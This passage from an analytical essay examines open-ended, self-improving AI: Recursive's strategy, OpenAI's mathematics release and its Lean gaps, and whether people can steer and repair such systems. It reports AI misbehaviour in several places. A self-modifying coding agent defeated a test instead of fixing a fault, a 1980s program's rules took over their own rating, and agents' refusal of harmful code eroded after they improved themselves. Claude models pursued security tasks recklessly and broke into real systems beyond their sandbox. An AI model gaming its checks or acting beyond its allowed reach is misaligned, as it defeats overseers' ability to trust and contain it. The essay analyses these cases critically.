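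A more pessimistic objection is that nobody can control such systems, so safeguards will either fail or remove the creativity that makes them worth having. Sheth and colleagues answer that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and prevent a harsh reaction later. This is a reason to look for safeguards, but it does not show that effective ones exist. If the pessimists are right, the sensible response would be to confine these systems or not deploy them at all. Sheth and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, since they first hold that developers must address the risks "before further development" but reject broad constraints on development when they reply to the pessimists.

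Sheth and colleagues also discuss two hopeful views. The first is that groups of agents might learn to cooperate without outside control. The researchers respond that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long-running, open-ended system. The second is that open-ended methods can make other AI safer by inventing varied attacks to test it with. The researchers accept this benefit but say the risks of the methods themselves still need to be studied.

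### Those who build it anyway

Jeff Clune, a co-author of the 2020 paper on creativity and control, also co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In his May 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that he takes the dangers extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them.

He expects superintelligence to help cure diseases, create abundance and protect the environment, and he thinks these benefits will probably outweigh the harms. He believes people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should help build it. He also points to his own and his colleagues' work on open-ended methods that automatically find surprising abilities and weaknesses in leading models. One of these, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts that make a model misbehave.

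The last reason has the most direct technical support, since developers can fix some of the weaknesses that such tools find. But the Go experiments showed that a defender trained against one series of attacks can still lose to new ones. The judgement about benefits is harder to assess because Clune neither estimates the risk nor says what level of risk would make him stop.

His argument from inevitability depends on what other developers do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. An invented game, not taken from Conitzer, shows why expectations matter. Each of two developers gets 4 points if both wait and 1 if both start. If only one starts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer who thinks the other will start with probability *p* expects 3 − 2*p* points from starting and 4 − 4*p*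 from waiting, so starting is better when *p* is above one half.

In this game, if both developers believed self-improving AI was inevitable, they would make it happen, while a trustworthy agreement to wait could prevent it. If a developer who started alone got 5 points instead of 3, each would do better to start whatever the other did, so an agreement would need enforcement. Conitzer argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes, which makes it hard to know which game is closer to reality. Even if someone will certainly build the technology, the date still matters for safety, and Clune does not discuss whether a well-funded new company brings it closer.

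According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, investors valued Recursive at $4.65 billion when it launched in May 2026. Richard Socher leads it with Tim Rocktäschel, the last-named author of the 2024 position paper, who previously led the open-endedness and self-improvement teams at Google DeepMind. In July, Amazon announced a $410 million agreement for Recursive to run its automated research system on Amazon's computers.

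On its website, Recursive promises: "Throughout, we will prioritize safety." It adds that the system must help humanity flourish, with the greatest benefits and reduced risks. An outsider could not use these aims to check whether the company had kept its promise. A commitment to pause if its own researchers could no longer explain the system's improvements, for example, would be easier to check and closer to the 2024 paper's recommendations.

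In the 2024 position paper, Rocktäschel and his co-authors wrote that any open-ended system worth building should "bring human observers along with it". His recent remarks seem at first to conflict with this. The Decoder reports that he uses the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with or understand. The company Recursive wants to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method. In the interview *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), one of its founders says that this includes coming up with ideas, carrying them out and validating the results.

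The two positions are compatible if the automated system also turns its discoveries into something people can learn. Hughes and colleagues point out that human technology has stayed open-ended for people because they compress knowledge into a form their collective memory can hold, and AI might help with that. But if people no longer propose, carry out or check the research, they lose their usual ways of understanding it. Automation would then remove the barrier for machines but not for people, and the system would no longer be open-ended for them.

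Edward Hughes has put more weight on society as a safeguard. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), he argued in a talk that people already raise children, who are intelligent and self-improving, safely because education, institutions and norms surround them. The 2024 paper contains a similar comparison with how societies govern increasingly capable people. The analogy supports keeping AI in contact with human institutions, but children learn slowly and are similar in nature to the adults who teach them. Air Street Press adds that the approach needs visibility, control and aligned incentives, none of which is guaranteed today.

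Recursive's first published results involved a much more limited kind of self-improvement. The company tested its system on AI research problems with clear measures of success, according to *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, released in June 2026. It also checked the results for reward hacks, where a system scores well without doing the intended task. People can supply a good test for such research problems and strengthen it when the system finds a loophole.

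Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that this becomes much harder when a system invents new concepts, because existing tests may not measure their value. The highest level on their four-level scale is a system that creates its own concepts and revises its own standards for judging them. In July 2026 they knew of no general AI system that clearly did this. They write that the mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, since the system could drift from its original goals or exploit its own measures of success. An early example is Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb, some of which gained high ratings by taking over the process that rated them.

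Cao and Yang make this argument briefly, among the limitations of their paper, and do not test it. The argument holds for any safeguard that the system can rewrite. A developer could avoid part of the problem by letting the system revise its scientific standards but not its permissions, its monitors or the means of shutting it down. That separation would be harder to maintain at a company whose system is meant to improve AI itself, because developing monitors is also AI research. Cao and Yang want such systems to include human oversight, outside validation and limits on self-modification from the start.

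## What has happened since on the disputed points

No system in use at the end of 2026 clearly meets the 2024 definition of open-endedness for human observers over a long period, although several meet part of it. In a 2026 talk, Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, said that AI research agents improve early on an open problem and then stall while human experts keep going, according to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). In October, OpenAI published an unreleased model's work on 372 open mathematics problems, some of them unsolved since the 1960s.

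These two pieces of evidence conflict less than they seem to. People had chosen the mathematics problems, about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and a proof has a clear test of success. In the abstract of another talk, *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, Raileanu adds that current systems struggle to come up with research problems of their own. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents also made progress mainly where success was easy to verify.

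Raileanu also said that agents rarely make conceptual leaps, but that claim has proved less accurate, at least in mathematics. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, wrote that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code". Aaronson (2026) published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release.

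The definition requires a system's products to stay novel and learnable for some observer, whether or not the system chooses its own problems. A single release can't show that they will stay so. A model left alone with a fixed list of 4,000 problems would eventually have nothing more to do. The model and the mathematicians who supply it with new problems may well be open-ended together. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' concession that a foundation model could qualify if someone kept giving it ideas and checking the results.

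Raileanu's team wants agents to rely less on people to set their problems. Its DiscoBench program generates more than 400 million AI research tasks, and agents trained on more varied tasks do better on tasks they have not seen. But AdA's gains levelled off despite a pool of billions of tasks, so the variety of DiscoBench's tasks will probably matter more than their number.

### Can people keep learning from superhuman work?

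The most direct test comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas they had extracted from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if a weaker network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it, and as new if AlphaZero's games reflected it better than human games did.

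Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves in them. All four did better on a fresh set afterwards. This comes close to measuring learnability as the 2024 paper defines it, because the researchers compared the same observers' predictions before and after they saw more of the program's work.

The experiment supports designing systems to teach. It shows less about whether people can follow such systems unaided, because the researchers had picked out the teachable concepts first, and nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be teachable. Four players are also a very small sample, and some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. All four were among the best players in the world, so the result may not apply to club players.

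OpenAI did not select its mathematics for how easily it could be taught. It released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from that paper. When a system builds on its own results, one mistake can invalidate several later results.

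About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Where the code covers a paper's main theorem, a mathematician can rely on the result without following the argument, which supports the objection that people can use an artifact they don't understand.

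Someone still has to understand what the code proves. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* of at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 makes the statement false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. It cannot detect when a true statement differs from the one the reader has in mind. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while the code proves one of its corollaries.

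Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. The company Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and as of November the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

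Mathematicians lived with this kind of gap before AI. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, notes that no human had fully understood the classification. While formalising it, Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. A research community can evidently make good use of a result that no member fully understands, as long as different people understand different parts.

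#### How well mathematicians are absorbing the results

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had yet understood "just about *any* of these proofs". Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked a model for the main properties of one construction, it assembled them from claims scattered across the paper. She also thought people had a lot to learn "from the aliens".

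Part of the difficulty is bad writing, which is easier to fix than a limit on human understanding. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed an unnamed person's opinion that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. That person also predicted that people would come to understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this would take time. According to the same message, someone had asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

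Some of the ideas were already familiar to specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was "stunned" to recognise a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another, in the solutions to two very different problems. If techniques recur like this across the collection, studying one solution should help an expert anticipate another, which would make the collection learnable for that expert. One mathematician's reaction is only weak evidence of this, and nobody has measured it.

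The concern persisted in late November, when Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, addressed the complaint that the proofs give no insight. Letovsky, an AI researcher who once studied how programmers understand unfamiliar code, hopes that work on understanding software can help, since proofs and programs are closely related. If it can, explaining AI mathematics may be partly an engineering problem.

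OpenAI has accepted that publishing a proof does not complete the work. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand three further results. Nine mathematicians and physicists had also formed AGMAI, an independent group that advises AI companies on such releases and is concerned with "deep human understanding of mathematics". Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

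All of this shows that a model can produce results much faster than people can absorb them. It doesn't show that people can no longer learn from AI, because it covers less than two months and mathematicians often need years to absorb a major proof by a human. A complexity budget like the one Sheth and colleagues propose would have spread the 372 results over a longer period, but it would also have delayed theorems that some mathematicians could use at once.

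Leaving the proofs unread also has a practical downside. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do "all sorts of new things" with them, some of practical value. But he concedes that people could leave the understanding to AI too. The shared interest in understanding that Hughes and colleagues rely on therefore holds only while human mathematicians are the ones developing the ideas further.

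Outside mathematics, the best evidence is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Codreanu and colleagues (2026), *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start their day by reviewing experiments that agents ran overnight, which would add to the checking.

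The survey gives only moderate support to the worry about pace. It relies on the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of hypotheses may just mean that they have more good ideas. A backlog is also fairly safe, because an untested hypothesis has no effect until someone acts on it.

### Can people steer systems that change themselves?

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built a program whose design comes closer to open-endedness. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a fixed foundation model and the software that directs it. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, the parent rewrites its own software, and the child joins the archive if it still works. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked as parents, but weaker ones can be picked too.

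Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The gains were smaller when the researchers removed either the archive or the agents' ability to improve how they modify themselves. This supports the view of Ecoffet and colleagues that a search needs stepping stones, because an agent with an unimpressive score can have valuable descendants.

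The program built by Zhang and colleagues is weaker evidence that people can steer open-ended systems. It had a clear objective, the benchmark score, but Hughes and colleagues worry most about systems that have none. The score can't rise above 100% and the underlying model never changes, so the program is open-ended only for a while, if at all. Even with these limits, one agent that was supposed to fix a known fault raised its score by defeating the test without fixing the fault. The researchers could trace what had happened because they had kept the earlier versions. A developer who wants to steer such a system should keep the records and the tests where the agents cannot edit them.

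Systems without a clear objective need some other signal to guide them. Raileanu's team uses a language model to judge what a person would find interesting, much like the proxy observer that Hughes and colleagues proposed. She regards the choice of signal as the main unsolved problem. According to Air Street Press's summary of her view, researchers have good search algorithms once they know what to reward, but still cannot reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end. There has therefore been little progress on the 2024 paper's question about steering.

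An agent can also become less safe when nobody has changed its goal. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents before and after the agents had improved themselves on ordinary tasks. After one coding agent built up a memory of its past work, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In another test, a program rearranged the steps by which an agent wrote code, and refusals fell from 46.3% to 6.3%.

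The underlying model stayed the same in both tests, so a developer who had approved the model and then stopped checking would have missed the change. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim by Sheth and colleagues that safety tests go out of date. The agents were not fully open-ended, however, and only a modest amount of self-improvement undid much of their caution. The experiments also suggest repeating the safety tests whenever an agent's memory or working method changes, as a practical remedy. Shao and colleagues could run such tests because they knew which harm to look for.

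#### When the simulation is connected to the world

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues could still write that open-ended systems acted in narrow simulations. AdA, for example, could not affect anything outside its 3D world.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour in these cases.

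These incidents make the 2024 remark outdated because an agent now uses the same general tools inside a test as outside it. A command that attacks a practice machine will also attack a real one, so one wrong setting can turn an experiment into an intrusion. The models were doing tasks that people had set, so the incidents are not evidence about endless invention. But an open-ended search would probably try many more unusual actions than these models did, and the same barriers would have to contain it. The case for restricting what an agent can reach, whatever it believes about its surroundings, is therefore stronger than it was in 2024.

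### Do repairs keep pace with failures?

Anti-fragile safety depends on people fixing problems at least as fast as new ones become dangerous. Software security offers a rough test of this because AI now finds many software flaws. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

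That means about 4% of the 5,083 flaws had been fixed. The backlog grows each week by the number of flaws reported minus the number repaired. For example, if finders reported 100 flaws a week and maintainers repaired 20, the backlog would grow by 80 a week. A tool that doubled only the rate of finding flaws would raise that to 180. Better detection makes software safer only if someone acts on the reports, and attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime.

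The ledger is a snapshot, so it can't show how quickly the backlog is changing. Many of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger did not yet mark as fixed. The flaws are also in ordinary software, not in an open-ended AI. The figures support doubts that responses will keep pace, but they show a shortage of repair work, which developers could reduce by paying for more repairs or automating them.

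Automation has already helped greatly with checking mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and could do it in 30 hours by November. Specialists still want people to set the pace. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see great potential in a well-coordinated effort but are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

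AI can also help repair other AI. Developers can train a model on the harmful prompts that Rainbow Teaming finds, and Air Street Press describes the resulting model as measurably harder to break. Anti-fragile safety calls for this kind of improvement through failure, although the Go experiments are a reason for caution.

OpenAI's handling of its mathematics is a more complete example of people adapting. It withdrew the three faulty papers within a day. It promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its statement on the October release, to improve the exposition and citations in future papers, and less than three weeks later it was trying out the shepherds. This is close to the quick, after-the-fact adjustment that Hughes and colleagues recommend. It was also an easy case, because a faulty proof harms almost nobody while it waits for correction. The maintainers of vulnerable software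 don't have that time, and neither would anyone responding to an AI that had already acted in the world.
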